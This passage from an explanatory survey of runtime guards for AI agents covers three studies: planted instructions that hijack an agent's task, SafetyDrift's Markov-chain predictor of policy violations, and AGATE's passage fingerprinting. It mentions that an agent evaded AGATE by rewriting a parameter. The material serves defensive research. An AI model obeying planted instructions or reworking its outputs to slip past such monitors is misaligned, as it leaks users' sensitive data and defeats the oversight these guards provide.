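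Zhou and colleagues used a harsher test. Whenever an agent in Elba read a planted instruction, they replaced its whole task with the attacker's text. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded with the checks off, depending on the model, but all 2,940 failed once the checks were on.

### Guards that summarize the run

Labels record where each piece of data came from. A cheaper guard can keep a short summary of the whole run. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe one that tries to predict violations several steps ahead. Its summary has three variables:

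- data exposure: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials;
- tool escalation: the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used, from reading files to using the network;
- reversibility: whether anyone can undo what the agent has done.

These variables have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve fixed rules assign each combination to a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For the payroll agent, reading the file makes the run "mild", because the agent has accessed sensitive data. Sending any email then makes the run "violated", because the agent has combined sensitive data with an irreversible use of the network.

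The predictions come from a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from recorded runs. If P is the table of probabilities, the probability of going from level i to a violation within h steps is the corresponding entry of P^h. A run at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step and a 46% chance within five. The guard intervenes when the probability passes a threshold.

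The model also implies that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran forever, though real agents finish their tasks and stop. This result follows largely from the model's design, because the data and tool levels never fall and a run can't leave the violated level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the guard with 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. They used 285 runs to estimate the chances and the other 72 to test the predictions.

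| Guard | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| language model judging one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| language model with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift warned of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, but the type of task may account for most of its accuracy. The guard receives the task's category and uses a separate Markov chain for each category. Violations occurred in all 100 runs of communication tasks and 80 of 100 runs of data-handling tasks, but only 6 of 157 runs of technical tasks.

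A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 other runs. In a test set with the same proportions, it would catch 36 of 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs, which matches SafetyDrift's percentages exactly. But the rule would flag a task before it began, whereas SafetyDrift flags one only after the agent has accessed sensitive data.

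The definition of a violation is also a problem, because it comes from the same summary the guard uses. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier can't inspect an email's contents. An agent that removed every private detail from a report before sending it would still count as a violator, which may help explain the 100% rate for communication tasks. The language-model judges may have scored badly partly because they were judging a different question.

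### What a summary can capture

A guard that relies on a summary of past actions must treat histories with the same summary alike. It can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if the rule always allows the same next actions after such histories. SafetyDrift's summary is enough to enforce broad rules such as "no email after opening the payroll file".

The summary can't be used to enforce a limit on the total amount released, because the data level is the same after one answer about a salary as after thirteen. It also can't be used to distinguish an email with salary figures from one about a delay. The summary is the same whether the choice is Tuesday or Thursday, and a more detailed summary would still describe only one run.

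*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a more detailed history. Its guard stores fingerprints of short passages that the agent has read and checks later outgoing data for the same passages. It also records each approval with the exact action it covers, when it expires and how many times it can be used. Changing the recipient therefore requires a new approval, and text in a document can't serve as one.

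This guard could detect a line copied from the payroll file into an email and still allow a message about a delay. But it detects only nearly unchanged text, and in testing an agent got past it by rewriting a parameter. The guard also blocked legitimate reuse of text, stopping at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.
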